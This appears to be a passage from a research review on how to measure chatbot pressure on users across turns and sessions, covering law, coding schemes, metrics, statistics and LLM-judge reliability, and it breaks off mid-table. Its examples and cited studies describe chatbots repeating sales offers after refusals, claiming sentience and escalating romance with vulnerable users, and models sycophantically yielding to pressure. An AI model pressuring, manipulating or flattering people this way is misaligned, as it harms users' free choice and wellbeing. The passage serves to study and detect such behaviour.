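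The definition of a call can also be disputed. AR Daily Digest (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled a text message is not a "telephone call" under the part of another law that lets people sue over unwanted marketing. Other appeals courts disagree. A limit on a chatbot's offers would raise similar questions, such as whether a "subscribe" button or "let me know if you change your mind" counts as an offer.

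A limit of seven would be far too high for a chatbot. Debt collectors need several calls because people often don't answer, whereas a chatbot's offer usually reaches the user the first time. A closer parallel is the seven days collectors must wait after a conversation about a debt before calling again. In the dinner example, this rule would allow the first offer and flag the other five, which all came within two days of the first refusal.

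### Rules written for AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities linked to age, disability or social and economic circumstances.

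Neither ban mentions repeated requests, but the Act's introduction refers to harms that "may be accumulated over time". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also give an example of prolonged pressure, in which a game uses personalised and unpredictable rewards to keep children playing. A chatbot that wore someone down until they handed over their savings might therefore break the law, but six polite offers of a cheap subscription almost certainly wouldn't cause enough harm to do so.

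New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, requires operators who know a user is a minor to remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. These reminders depend on how long the conversation lasts, so a chatbot could still plead with a user many times between them.

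Both laws also require operators to have a procedure for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. This requirement supports raising the subject of help but does not specify how often a chatbot should return to it after a user refuses. The laws require some repetition, so a measure that flagged every repeated message would count a break reminder meant to protect a child as pressure on that child.

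## How can pressure across turns and sessions be measured?

To measure pressure that builds up, researchers need to record who asked for what, how the other party answered and what happened next. Their main choice is how much of the conversation to treat as one unit. A larger unit can capture patterns that a smaller one misses, but it takes longer to label, and the same logs yield fewer data points.

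An invented conversation shows how much the choice matters. A man uses a travel company's chatbot to plan a weekend in Lisbon. The chatbot is also meant to sell insurance and get him to sign up for fare alerts.

| Turn | Speaker | What happens | Price of insurance offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Asks what to see | |
| 2 | Chatbot | Answers, then offers basic travel insurance | £12 |
| 3 | User | Declines the insurance and asks about trams | |
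| 4 | Chatbot | Explains the trams, then offers fare alerts | |
| 5 | User | Declines the alerts and asks about restaurants | |
| 6 | Chatbot | Suggests restaurants, then offers insurance that also covers his phone | £18 |
| 7 | User | Declines the insurance and asks about beaches | |
| 8 | Chatbot | Describes two beaches | |
| 9 | User | Asks what to pack | |
| 10 | Chatbot | Gives a packing list, then offers insurance that also covers cancellation | £24 |
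| 11 | User | Accepts | |
| 12 | Chatbot | Confirms the purchase | |

Each of the chatbot's six messages is polite and true. A coder using a codebook of cues such as guilt and false urgency flags none of them.

### From one turn to many sessions

The smallest useful unit is a single turn labelled in light of the turns before it, which lets an annotator flag turns 6 and 10 of the Lisbon conversation as repeats after refusal. But an LLM judge that rereads the full history before labelling each turn of a 1,000-turn conversation has to process about 500,000 earlier turns, counting rereads.

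An option that takes less work is to pair each refusal with the chatbot's next reply. Relational control coding, a method from communication research that Edna Rogers and Richard Farace published in 1975, uses similar pairs. Annotators label each message by how it responds to the previous one, then examine the labels in pairs. A message is "one-up" if it tries to take control, "one-down" if it gives way and "one-across" if it does neither. A refusal is one-up. If the chatbot accepts it, the reply is one-down, but if the chatbot makes the offer again, the reply is also one-up and the two sides are competing for control.

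Pairs are quick to label because the annotator reads only two messages. But in the Lisbon conversation, none of the three refusals is immediately followed by the same request. After the man declines insurance in turn 3, the chatbot asks about something else, and after he declines it again in turn 7, the chatbot asks for nothing. A chatbot that waits one reply before repeating a request would get a perfect score.

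Lag sequential analysis deals with this delay. The psychologist Gene Sackett developed it in the 1970s to study streams of behaviour, such as those between mothers and infants. It compares how often one behaviour follows another after one step, two steps, three steps and so on with how often it happens overall. For a request that follows a refusal $k$ turns later, the ratio is

$$L_k = \frac{P(\text{request at turn } t+k \mid \text{refusal at turn } t)}{P(\text{request in any chatbot turn})}$$

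The chatbot offers insurance in three of its six turns, so the overall rate is 50 per cent. It never offers insurance one turn after the man declines it, so $L_1$ = 0. Three turns after he declines, it offers insurance both times, so $L_3$ = 2. Two refusals are far too few to establish a pattern, but the same result over hundreds of conversations would show that the chatbot tends to skip one reply and then offer insurance again.

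An episode is a larger unit that runs from the chatbot's first request for something until the user accepts or the chatbot stops asking. The Lisbon conversation has two episodes, one with three attempts to sell insurance and one with a single attempt to set up alerts. Annotators have to decide which requests belong together, and this can change the result. If they treat the £12, £18 and £24 policies as three different products, they will count no repeated requests. They also need a rule for when the chatbot has stopped asking, such as 20 turns without another request.

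Rating the whole conversation avoids some of these decisions. Researchers who study motivational interviewing have long combined such ratings with counts of behaviours. In this style of counselling, the counsellor tries to draw out a client's own reasons to change, for instance to drink less, and avoids arguing for the change, so anyone checking the quality of a session has to distinguish encouragement from pressure. Coders using one common scheme, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, count behaviours such as confronting the client and rate the session on five-point scales for qualities such as empathy and partnership.

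The same combination would suit chatbots. Annotators could count the repeats and also rate, from 1 to 5, how easily the user could say no and still get help. If conversations with few repeats often get low ratings, the codebook is probably missing some kinds of pressure. But the rating depends on each annotator's idea of reasonable selling, so one person could plausibly give the Lisbon conversation a 2 and another a 4.

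The largest unit is the record of one user over many sessions. Only this unit would show a pattern such as one polite offer every evening, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One log contained 984 conversations over 583 days, but others contained only one. Logs often don't include everything a person has said to chatbots.

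Even a complete log needs some reconstruction. ChatGPT saves a conversation as a branching tree because users can edit a message or ask for a new answer, so the researchers had to choose one branch. If a user had asked for a new answer to get rid of a sales offer, the offer could have disappeared from the analysis. Conversations can also be connected in ways that can't be seen in any single one. For example, one user pasted the same message into many conversations to bring back the chatbot's personality.

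### Four measures

Four simple measures describe most of what happens in the Lisbon conversation. The most direct is the share of refusals that the chatbot does not accept:

$$\text{repeat rate} = \frac{\text{refusals followed by the same request}}{\text{all refusals}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A refusal counts in the top line if the chatbot repeats the request at any later point before the user brings up the subject again. Refusals in the user's last message don't count at all, because the chatbot had no chance to repeat the request.

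The number of attempts per episode shows how long the chatbot keeps trying:

$$\text{attempts per episode} = \frac{\text{requests}}{\text{episodes}} = \frac{4}{2} = 2$$

This average doesn't show that the chatbot tried three times to sell insurance and once to set up alerts, so researchers should also report the highest number of attempts.

The trend in request size is the slope of a straight line through the requests in one episode. If $s_i$ is the size of request number $i$, and $\bar{i}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages, then

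$$b = \frac{\sum_i (i-\bar{i})(s_i-\bar{s})}{\sum_i (i-\bar{i})^2} = \frac{(-1)(-6) + (0)(0) + (1)(6)}{2} = 6$$

Each offer is £6 more expensive than the one before, so the escalation is easy to measure from the prices. For requests such as "tell me about your family", researchers would need to create their own scale, and the measured rate of escalation would depend on that scale.

The time until the user yields is the number of turns between the first request and the acceptance:

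$$T = t_{\text{acceptance}} - t_{\text{first request}} = 11 - 2 = 9$$

The next table compares the original conversation with two variations. In one, the chatbot starts with the most expensive policy and ends with the cheapest. In the other, the chatbot's messages are the same as in the original, but the man asks in turn 5 whether any policy covers phones and in turn 9 whether any covers cancellation.

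| Version | Turns with a manipulative cue | Turns with an insurance offer | Repeat rate | Attempts per episode | Trend | Turns until he yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 2 | +£6 | 9 |
| Prices in reverse order | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 2 | −£6 | 9 |
| The man asks about better cover | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 2 | +£6 | 9 |

Both turn-level scores are the same in every row. The trend distinguishes rising prices from falling ones, but only the repeat rate distinguishes a pushy chatbot from one that answers a customer's questions. The other three measures would make the curious customer look just as pressured as the reluctant one. Researchers should therefore count invited and uninvited requests separately. Even then, the measures describe how a chatbot persists but not whether it had a good reason to.

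Measuring the time until someone yields also takes care, because many people never do. An average over those who gave in leaves out everyone who held out or left. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients drop out of a trial, and they usually handle it with the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the chance of yielding at each step among the people still present. Suppose 100 users get an offer, 10 accept and 30 close the app. Of the 60 who get a second offer, 6 accept. A tenth of those present accepted each time, so the estimated share who would yield within two offers is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. The raw figure is 16 per cent. The estimate is fair only if the people who left were as likely to accept as those who stayed, and people who leave because the offers annoy them were probably less likely to.

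### What counts as a refusal

The repeat rate depends on recognising when someone has refused, and people rarely say no outright. In *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations*, Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to label how speakers responded to suggestions and information in 955 Korean conversations about decisions such as what to eat or where to travel.

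| Response | Share of 5,785 responses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | 1.9% | 112 |
| Implicit rejection | 22.5% | 1,299 |
| Putting off the decision | 15.6% | 902 |
| Implicit agreement | 22.5% | 1,303 |
| Explicit agreement | 33.2% | 1,922 |
| Other | 4.3% | 247 |

Someone might reject an idea implicitly by suggesting something else, avoiding the question or giving a reason for disliking it. A researcher who counted only explicit rejections would find 112 refusals in these conversations. Adding implicit rejections would raise the total to 1,411, and adding postponed decisions would raise it to 2,313, about 20 times the explicit count.

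These were conversations between people, who may be blunter with a chatbot than with a friend. Kang and colleagues also checked GPT-4's labels against human judgement in small batches but reported no agreement score. Still, the definition of refusal could easily reverse a comparison between two chatbots. Suppose one chatbot asks again after all three explicit refusals it receives and after 10 of 40 implicit ones. Its repeat rate is 100 per cent if only explicit refusals count, and 30 per cent if implicit ones count too. Reporting both rates would be sensible, since ignoring "no" is worse than missing a hint.

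### Coding both sides

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) labelled both the chatbot's moves and the user's position in a randomised trial. Young adults in the US spent four days thinking about their careers. Some talked to GPT-4o, while others answered nearly identical questions on a static form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who talked to the chatbot ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful.

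To find out why, the researchers coded all 17,930 turns. They marked nine types of chatbot move, including praise, advice and demands for a decision, where the chatbot asked the participant to settle on one goal, obstacle, strategy or step. They also recorded whether each participant turn explored options, committed to one, described a problem, changed an earlier position or said very little, and rated how certain its wording was from 1 to 5. They adapted these codes from motivational interviewing research, which has found that how firmly clients state a commitment predicts whether they later act on it.

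Language models did most of the labelling, after two people had coded 200 turns to check the scheme. The two people agreed well on demands for a decision (kappa 0.80) and on certainty (0.79 on a version of kappa that allows for near misses).

Because both the chatbot's and the participants' turns were labelled, the researchers could trace each demand to its answer and the chatbot's next move. In the larger study, 1,145 demands received an answer, and 15.3 per cent of those answers were not decisions. Some participants combined the options, and others said they didn't know. The chatbot almost always asked again, and 55 per cent of these exchanges then ended in a commitment. Average certainty in those commitments was only 3.82, compared with 4.31 for all decisions the chatbot had asked for and 4.35 for decisions participants volunteered. About one exchange in nine ended with the participant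 describing obstacles or frustration.

Whole-session scores would have hidden this, because participants generally sounded more certain at the end (4.32) than at the start (4.11). Counting demands would also have missed it, because a count doesn't include people's answers.

Asking twice may not have caused the weaker commitments, because people who hesitate are probably less sure to begin with. Their decisions might have been just as tentative if the chatbot had waited. Repeating the demand was also much milder than repeating a sales offer after someone has clearly said no, because the participants had joined a programme designed to help them choose a career path, and those who combined two options had not refused to choose.

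The same problem affects the study's main result. Among 107 participants, those who received more demands over the four days reported more doubt afterwards, after the researchers adjusted for initial doubt. An increase of one standard deviation in demands was associated with an increase of 0.25 standard deviations in doubt (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36). But the chatbot asked again when people hesitated, so indecision could have caused both the extra demands and the later doubt. The link between demands and doubt was the only one of 32 tested that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and it was weaker in the smaller study (0.10), where it could have been chance.

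Nepal and colleagues also compared each day's conversation with how the participant felt that evening. None of the 48 tests found a reliable link. The evening surveys asked about mood and identity in general and did not measure career doubt, so the two sets of results aren't comparable and can't show that the effect appears only when demands accumulate over several days.

### A score that carries over

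Most of these measures need a complete conversation, but an operator may want to stop pressure while it is building up. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, describe a filter with a running score, which they designed to stop chatbots from helping users manipulate other people. An LLM judge labels each turn, and the filter converts the labels into a risk score $r_t$. It then adds this to a fraction $\lambda$ of the previous total:

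$$c_t = \max(0, \; \lambda c_{t-1} + r_t), \qquad \lambda = 0.85$$

The filter steps in if a single turn scores at least 5 or the running total reaches 6. It also reacts immediately to certain serious labels, such as financial grooming. If four turns in a row each score 2, the total rises from 2 to 3.7, 5.1 and 6.4, so the filter steps in at the fourth turn even though every turn is well below 5.

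The researchers tested the filter on 1,000 invented five-turn conversations. In half, the user wanted help manipulating someone, and in the other half, a possible victim wanted advice. Without a filter, eight models helped the would-be manipulators in an average of 79 per cent of conversations, according to GPT-4o-mini. When the filter checked the models' replies, this fell to 10 per cent.

The test reveals little about the running total, though. The filter stepped in exactly as often with only the single-turn limit as with only the limit on the total. A manipulator's conversation typically scored about 13 to 15 in a single turn, so neither version needed scores to accumulate across turns. The conversations also included no chatbot pressuring its own user.

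The formula could be adapted to repeated offers, but the current settings would miss most of them. If every turn scores $r$, the total levels off at $r$ / (1 − 0.85), so turns that score less than 0.9 never bring it to 6. An offer that scores 2 and comes once every ten turns never takes the total above 2.5, because each score has mostly faded by the next offer. To catch slow persistence, a developer could reduce the total once a week instead of every turn, or keep it from fading after the user has clearly refused.

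### Patterns in 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues looked for patterns over time in a much larger set of real messages. Their 19 logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest of which had 5,067 messages. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the user had invented faster-than-light travel. The researchers read the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings.

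Gemini 3 Flash applied the codes to every message, using the three preceding messages as context. It scored each possible match from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted matches that scored at least 7, or at least 9 for codes where mistakes seemed more serious or more likely. Its agreement with the majority of human annotators was moderate on 560 sampled messages (kappa 0.566). Agreement was much higher for the chatbot's romantic interest (0.898) and claims of sentience (0.886), though each of these figures comes from only 20 messages. Agreement was almost zero for the chatbot's friendly affection (0.028).

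Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in at least five messages, and 18 of the 19 chatbots claimed or implied at least five times that they were sentient.

To see which codes follow each other, the researchers used a method close to lag sequential analysis. They found every message with a code $X$ and checked whether a code $Y$ appeared in the next three messages. They then compared this with how often $Y$ would appear in any three messages if it were scattered at random. If $p_Y$ is the share of messages with that code, the chance is

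$$P(Y \text{ within 3 messages}) = 1 - (1 - p_Y)^3$$

After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it within three messages were 7.4 times as high, and the odds that it would claim or imply that it was sentient were 3.9 times as high. Ratios of odds like these sound larger than the equivalent ratios of probabilities. Romantic interest from the chatbot appears in about 11.5 per cent of all messages, which gives a chance of about 31 per cent that it appears at least once in any three. An odds ratio of 7.4 would raise that chance to about 77 per cent, which is two and a half times as high.

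The ratios don't necessarily mean that the chatbots were reacting to what the users had just said. Suppose one user flirts, and his chatbot flirts in half of its messages, whatever he writes. Another user never flirts, and neither does that user's chatbot. If their logs are equally long, the chatbots flirt in 25 per cent of their messages overall but in 50 per cent of their replies to flirtatious messages. Flirting would seem to double the chance of a flirtatious reply, although it has no effect. To rule this out, researchers could shuffle the messages within each conversation and check whether the pattern disappears.

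The researchers also tested whether some codes go with longer conversations. For each message, they counted how many more messages followed in the same conversation and fitted the regression

$$\log(\text{messages remaining}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{code} + \beta_2 \cdot f + \varepsilon$$

Here "code" is 1 if the message has the code and 0 if it doesn't, and $f$ is the fraction of the conversation already past. Because the outcome is a logarithm, $e^{\beta_1}$ is how many times as many messages follow when the code is present. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was over 50 per cent longer.

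This result mainly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. The regression can't show that romance keeps people talking, or even that the conversations became longer after the romance began. A message that is a fraction $f$ of the way through a conversation of $N$ messages has $N(1-f)$ messages after it, so at any given fraction, a message has more messages after it only if the whole conversation is longer. For example, the message one-fifth of the way through has 800 messages after it in a 1,000-message conversation and 80 in a 100-message conversation, regardless of its content.

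A better comparison would take conversations that have reached, say, their 50th message and check whether those with romantic messages by then continue for longer. But this would not establish cause either. Someone who is lonely or enjoys role-play may both flirt more and stay longer. Long conversations also give romance more time to develop, and the chatbot's safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on. Everyone in the study had reported harm, so the study can't compare them with people who flirted with a chatbot and were fine. Moore and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and call for research on causes.

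None of the 28 codes records a refusal or a repeated request, so the study doesn't measure persistence. But the same analysis would work with "the user declines" as $X$ and "the chatbot makes the request again" as $Y$. With a window of three messages, it would find both repeats in the Lisbon conversation. It would miss a request repeated in a new conversation the next day, because it treats each conversation separately.

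### From pressing models to pressing people

An experiment could show whether repeated requests cause people to give in, which logs can't, and researchers already run suitable experiments on language models. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested how easily eight models adopt an answer that a user keeps suggesting. Each conversation began with a neutral question, such as what the capital of France is or whether to take a bath or a walk. In the next three turns, a scripted user pushed a particular answer, which was wrong whenever the question had a correct answer.

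The 13 versions of the experiment used the same script except for an opening sentence. One version omitted this sentence, so the user only repeated the suggestion. In the others, the user added a bad argument, such as a claim of expertise, or an emotion, such as despair. Models that had not agreed at the start adopted the suggested answer by the end in 15.0 per cent of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9 per cent with bad arguments and 13.2 per cent with emotions.

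So the added arguments and emotions didn't help, but this doesn't mean that repetition caused the concessions. Of the models' final concessions, 84.0 per cent first appeared after the first push, 9.3 per cent after the second and 6.6 per cent after the third. The published totals imply that, of the models that had not yet agreed, about 11 per cent did so after the first push, about 1.4 per cent after the second and about 1 per cent after the third. Some of that drop is inevitable, because the models easiest to persuade give in first.

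Researchers could reverse the roles and have an AI assistant press people. Participants would choose between two options, and the assistant would push the one they hadn't chosen for three turns, using scripted wording. The researchers would record each person's choice after every turn to measure how long they took to yield. As in the original, they would exclude anyone who preferred the assistant's option from the start.

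The design would need two changes. First, one group should hear the suggestion once and then talk about something else for two turns. Every conversation in the original had three pushes, and comparing this new group with one that hears all three would show what the repetition adds. Second, some participants should hear the same words three times. The wording in the original became more direct each time, ending with "Please, just tell me plainly", and keeping it constant would let the researchers separate the effect of repetition from that of bluntness.

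The experiment on models also shows why people's initial certainty matters. On hard logic puzzles, models gave up the right answer in 3.5 per cent of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle, but adopted the suggested answer in 35.5 per cent when they couldn't. Yang and colleagues call the first a flip and the second deference. People without a firm opinion may likewise have good reason to follow the assistant. Researchers studying people would need to ask participants how certain they were before the first push, and focus mainly on those who were certain and gave in anyway.

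Researchers should also ask people for their choice again after the conversation, when the assistant can no longer respond. Some models took back their concessions before the end. When the user's mood changed between pushes, GPT-5.6-Luna withdrew 56.5 per cent of the concessions it had made after the first or second push. If a person agrees in the third turn but chooses their original option in private an hour later, the pressure worked only while the assistant was present.

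## How far can measurements across turns be trusted?

Turns in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so a log of 10,000 turns can contain far less evidence than 10,000 independent turns would. Researchers can correct for this, but they may be left with few independent cases. Their labels are also much more reliable for some questions than for others, and people who leave because of the pressure may be missing from the results.

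### Why turns are not independent observations

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot writes longer messages when it is pressing someone to buy something. She has a word count and a pressure label for each of 200 chatbot turns from one conversation. An ordinary significance test treats these turns as 200 separate pieces of evidence. But if the chatbot spends turns 51 to 90 selling insurance and writes at length throughout, most of those 40 turns add little evidence beyond the first few.

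Statisticians measure this carry-over with the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each value in a series and the one before it. It is near 0 if knowing one value doesn't help to predict the next, and near 1 if the values change only slowly. From this they can estimate the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would provide as much evidence as the turns do. For a correlation between two series of $n$ turns, it is roughly

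$$n_{\text{eff}} = n \cdot \frac{1-\rho_x\rho_y}{1+\rho_x\rho_y}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the autocorrelations of the two series.

In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Ferdinand Schessl gives an example in which a measure and a label have a correlation of 0.15 over 200 pairs of turns. The measure has an autocorrelation of 0.8 and the label has one of 0.33, so the product of the two is 0.264. The 200 pairs are therefore equivalent to only 200 × (1 − 0.264) / (1 + 0.264), or about 117, independent pairs.

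An ordinary test of a 0.15 correlation across 200 observations gives p = 0.034, which most researchers would call significant. With the effective sample size, the correlation is unchanged but p rises to 0.11, so the evidence for it is weak.

The correction disappears if either series is independent from turn to turn, because the product is then zero. In Schessl's simulations of unrelated series, the ordinary test gave a false positive about 5 per cent of the time, as it should, when either series was independent, but up to 70.6 per cent of the time when both were strongly persistent.

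Cumulative measures are especially vulnerable to autocorrelation because each value includes all the earlier ones. A running count of repeated requests might go 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, and by turn 100, one more turn can hardly change the total. The count also never falls, so it will correlate with anything else that tends to happen late in a conversation, such as the user saying goodbye. In Schessl's data, cumulative measures had an average autocorrelation of 0.91, compared with 0.17 for measures of how far the meaning shifts from one turn to the next.

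### Resampling whole conversations

Schessl tested how much this matters in a study of manipulation. The data were 202 conversations between four German-speaking users and four chatbots, with 11,639 turn pairs (a user's message and the reply). An LLM judge labelled each reply, for example as manipulative or not. Schessl then calculated 66 measures of the text and tested 113 combinations of a measure and a label. Ordinary tests, with a standard adjustment for the number of tests, showed 65 significant associations. After Schessl corrected for dependence, 35 remained significant and 30 (46.2 per cent) did not.

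All 65 associations would have passed if the formula for effective sample size had been the only test. The failures appeared when Schessl resampled whole conversations, drawing 202 at random from the original 202 and putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. Schessl then pooled the turns from the drawn conversations, recalculated the correlation and repeated the process 2,000 times. Each conversation is missing from about 37 per cent of these samples, so a correlation that depends on one very long conversation will vary widely between them. Resampling single turns would hide this problem because it would break up the conversations.

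The most persistent of the 66 measures had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label over 11,395 turn pairs, which an ordinary test would call overwhelming evidence. But 58 of the 2,000 draws gave a correlation of zero or less, and the p-value was

$$p = \frac{2 \times (58+1)}{2{,}000+1} \approx 0.059$$

Within conversations, the correlation was only 0.024. The measure mainly separated conversations with a lot of manipulation from those with little, and hardly helped to find the manipulative turns inside a conversation. A running count of sales offers could mislead researchers in the same way, because it might be higher in pushy conversations without showing that users give in as the offers add up.

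The share of such findings that fail varies with the data and the method, so 46.2 per cent is not a general estimate. One user supplied 79.1 per cent of the turn pairs, and when Schessl left out one user at a time, the share ranged from 43.3 to 67.5 per cent under a slightly different version of the test. A different treatment of missing values at the start of conversations lowered the main figure to 36.1 per cent. In three public collections of conversations between people, the share was 0, 0 and 5.3 per cent. Those collections each had at least 1,000 conversations, and their labels showed little or no persistence.

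An association that fails the stricter test may still be real, because stricter tests miss more real effects. Schessl had set aside 36 conversations to check the findings from the rest. In those 36, 10 of the 35 associations that had passed the stricter test held up, compared with 2 of the 21 that had passed only the ordinary one. This favours the stricter test, though most findings in both groups didn't replicate, and the same user dominated the 36 conversations.

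More persistent measures did not fail more often either. On the manipulation label, half the tests failed for measures with high autocorrelation, the same share as for measures with low autocorrelation. Schessl also analysed recordings of demonstration counselling sessions, which give better evidence that cumulative measures are affected most. Resampling whole recordings instead of single utterances typically made the margins of error 1.7 times as wide. The margins became 1.8 to 4 times as wide for running totals, but grew by at most 35 per cent for changes from one utterance to the next.

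Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by calculating one figure per conversation, such as the repeat rate, and comparing conversations. But this makes the sample much smaller. Schessl's sample shrinks from 11,639 turn pairs to 202 conversations, or to four people if the question is how users differ.

### Does more context help annotators agree?

A small sample also makes it harder to tell how well annotators agree. *DialFork* (2026), a set of conversations in which a chatbot departs from the procedure it should follow, reports how well people agreed on one question about each conversation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, ran from 0.28 to 0.86, so the agreement could have been anywhere from poor to very good.

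Agreement can be higher for larger units for a reason that has little to do with better judgement. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, had people mark Reddit comments that targeted a person or group. Kappa rose from 0.58 for single comments to 0.63 for whole threads among experts, and from 0.36 to 0.54 among crowdworkers. But the researchers derived each thread's label from the comment labels, counting a thread as marked if the annotator had marked any comment in it, so two people who marked different comments would still agree about the thread. In the Lisbon conversation, one annotator might flag only turn 6 and another only turn 10, and they would agree that the chatbot pressed too hard but disagree about where.

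Even so, agreement fell on some narrower questions. Kappa among the experts dropped from 0.50 to 0.19 on whether a comment targeted someone outside the conversation.

Reading earlier messages can also change an annotator's label in either direction. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes two older experiments. In one, showing annotators the title and the previous comment changed 5 per cent of labels, mostly to "toxic". In the other, showing annotators the preceding thread cut the share of tweets they called abusive from 18 to 10 per cent. Labels for persistence would probably change in both directions too, because the earlier turns might contain either a refusal or an invitation.

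Context does not reliably make annotators agree, either. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), people rated posts about eight social groups, first without context and then with surrounding comments written by GPT-4o. The comments reduced disagreement between members of the group and outsiders for posts about Asian and Black people, but increased it for the other six groups. Real comments might have had a different effect.

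Annotators may need more context than researchers usually give them. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, asked three people to explain 100 difficult messages from chats about cybercrime. On average, they got 2.7 right from the message alone and only 5.3 after also reading the 20 messages before it and the 20 after. With the full history of the channel, web searches and other outside help, they got 62.7 right. That last figure is probably too high, because the same three people agreed on the reference answers afterwards. It also doesn't show how much the history alone contributed.

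Agreement between annotators is also harder to judge when a label is rare. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), annotators who had read the ten preceding messages usually gave a message the same label, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.112, probably in part because harassment was rare. Repeats after refusal may be just as rare in ordinary chatbot logs, so researchers should report how well annotators agree on those cases.

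Long conversations also tire annotators and make them lose track. Siro and colleagues found that crowdworkers who saw only the user's first request gave ratings about as consistent as those who saw the whole dialogue, with much less effort. This worked because people looking for a film usually say what they want at the start. But a refusal can come at any point, and an annotator who reads a summary will see it only if the summary mentions it.

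### How well do LLM judges handle long conversations?

Fatigue doesn't affect LLM judges, but their reliability depends heavily on the question they are asked. Three studies compare their labels with people's: *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset about changes of tone during a conversation; *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests assistants that use software tools; and *ES-MemEval* (2026), which covers long-term emotional support.

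| Source | What the judge assessed | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| *ConvoDrift* | Whether the tone changed | 0.888 |
| *ToolTurns* | Whether the assistant completed the task | 0.68 |
| *ToolTurns* | Quality of the dialogue | 0.53 |
| *ES-MemEval* | Quality of one system's support | 0.57 |
| *ES-MemEval* | Quality of another system's support | 0.19 |

The kappa of 0.19 understates how often the judge agreed with people. They gave the same score in 86.7 per cent of those dialogues, but kappa is low because nearly all the scores were high. The top row is more encouraging for research on persistence, because it shows that a judge can recognise a pattern across turns when researchers ask about it directly.

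LLM judges can also match experts in judging who gets their way. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) tests voice systems talking to each other. On a sample of 100 conversations, one LLM judge agreed with the majority of five experts 89.3 per cent of the time and another 85.0 per cent, while the experts agreed with each other 77 to 88 per cent of the time. In a different task, the two judges agreed in 89.9 per cent of 1,080 runs on whether a speaker who was avoiding a request had granted it. Researchers must make a similar judgement when they measure how long someone takes to yield.

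LLM judges are least reliable on items that people label differently. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The LLM judge did best on the items where all five agreed.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a much worse result. It compares the automatic quality check of a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore with a thorough human review. The check caught two of nine recurring faults in one batch of test conversations and none of 23 faults in another. Most of the faults it missed spanned several turns, such as failing to place an order after the customer confirmed it.

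But the LLM judge had detected many such faults. Its notes on 220 conversations described a problem with the order or its confirmation 114 times, and it filed 113 of these under "brand voice". The scoring sheet had only three headings, and none covered keeping track of an order. The pass-or-fail check also did not use the judge's scores. A better model would not have solved either problem. Researchers will probably get similar results if they give a judge a codebook without a category for repeated requests.

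A model judge can also agree well with human annotators overall and still miss most cases in one category. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, used Gemini 3 Flash to label conversations with companion chatbots. Its kappa with the two human annotators was 0.70 and 0.59, compared with 0.66 between the annotators. Yet it found only about a third of the replies in which the annotators saw the chatbot push back, set a boundary or refer the user to outside help.

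Chu and colleagues also tested how much context the judge needed. When Claude Opus 4.8 read 16 earlier turns instead of four, about 95 per cent of its labels for users and 90 per cent of its labels for chatbots stayed the same. Switching models changed three to five times as many labels. The choice of judge therefore affected the labels more than the amount of context did, but none of the categories required the judge to find an earlier refusal.

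Very high scores for long conversations may also be unreliable. In *SKG-Eval* (2026), an LLM judge gave one model's conversations 0.994 out of 1, while a system that tracks claims from turn to turn gave them 0.741. The judge seemed to score fluent writing highly and miss contradictions several turns apart. But both scores are automatic, and the gap between them doesn't show which is right.

### Does a judge's verdict survive pressure?

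Researchers sometimes challenge a judge's label, hoping to improve it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from a team at Meta, suggests that this usually makes the label worse. The team asked nine models for verdicts on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a text was toxic or written by AI, and then challenged each verdict for ten turns. The table shows the average share of verdicts that differed from the original. On the five-point scale, the team generally counted only changes of at least two points.

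| Challenge | Yes-or-no verdicts, turn 1 | Yes-or-no verdicts, turn 10 | Five-point scale, turn 1 | Five-point scale, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
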